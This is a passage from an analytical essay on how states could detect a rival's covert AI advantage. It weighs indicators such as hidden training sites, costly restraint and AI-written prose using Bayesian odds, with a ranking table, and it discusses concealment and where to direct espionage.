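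A leader's calm in a dispute is an ambiguous sign of an AI advantage, because it can also come from a spy's report, from ignorance or from a parliament that will not pay for a mobilisation. It is stronger evidence if the leader spends money or takes risks because of it, for example by sending air defences to another region. The leader can hide the calm by feigning some of the expected anxiety, for example by calling an emergency meeting or putting a few units on alert. This may carry little risk in a trade dispute, but a false alert near a nervous neighbour could start the crisis that the AI had predicted would not happen.

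### When everyone uses AI

A sign is useful only if it is more common among states with a covert lead than among states without one. Suppose 99 per cent of states with a lead have AI-written text in their documents. If only 10 per cent of other states do, finding such text would multiply the odds of a lead by 9.9, and a rival that had put the chance of a lead at 1 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent. If 95 per cent of other states do, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.04, and the rival's estimate would stay at about 1 per cent.

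Openly announced AI programmes have made most of the signs less informative. Agencies and armies everywhere advertise for AI engineers, buy chips and promise faster decisions, so a rival learns little from seeing another state do the same.

Careful concealment may itself create a sign. In an invented example, half the states with a covert lead remove every trace of AI from their prose, while only 5 per cent of other states show no trace. Finding a ministry whose prose shows no trace would then multiply the odds that its state has a lead by ten. A strict security rule or an old-fashioned minister could produce the same prose. Still, a state with a lead might do better to look like an average user of AI than like a government without it.

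The signs differ most in how easily ordinary modernisation explains them. The table ranks them from most to least useful for identifying a covert lead, judging each by its most informative form. The order is a judgment, since nobody has measured how often these signs occur with and without a covert lead.

| Sign | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A large training site that a state has tried to hide | Other secret computing, such as weapons research |
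| Costly confidence or restraint, repeated across unrelated disputes | Spies, broken ciphers or very good diplomats |
| A service gives up valuable collection, or seeks material that only an exceptional analyst could use | A budget cut, or cheaper satellites and data |
| Detailed replies to surprises within an hour | Commercial AI and fewer layers of approval |
| Key researchers disappear from public view | Commercial secrecy |
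| Data purchases far beyond what the staff could read | Ordinary software, or data that nobody uses |
| Chips and electricity for running models | Almost any other use of AI |
| AI-written official prose | A press officer with a chatbot |

The hidden training site comes first because a state that is merely modernising has little reason to hide one. But a state can have a covert lead without such a site by using a model that a company trained openly and then did not release. Failing to find a site is therefore weak evidence that there is no lead.

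### Adding weak signs together

Several weak signs can amount to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance that a state has a covert lead at 1 per cent, then finds five signs, each twice as likely with a lead as without one. Each sign doubles the odds, so they rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a chance of about 24 per cent.

Signs are weaker evidence when they share a cause. Three of the five might be new chips, new data contracts and new AI staff, which could all come from one modernisation budget. Suppose every state with a covert lead has such a budget, half of the others do, and the budget always produces all three signs. Together the three signs only double the odds, because a rival that has found the chips could already predict the contracts and the staff. With the two remaining signs, the odds rise to 8 to 99, or a chance of about 7 per cent.

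A rival should therefore look for signs that do not share a cause, such as the same budget, minister or crisis. New chips and a change in satellite collection are stronger evidence than new chips and a new AI department. The rival should also compare the state with others modernising at the same pace, because if every foreign ministry becomes faster in the same year, that is weak evidence that any one of them has the advantage.

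A 7 per cent chance is far too low to justify an accusation, but it may be enough to decide where to spy. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. A stolen message that described the model and named the ministry using it could confirm its use, so analysts would not have to infer it from power use or prose.
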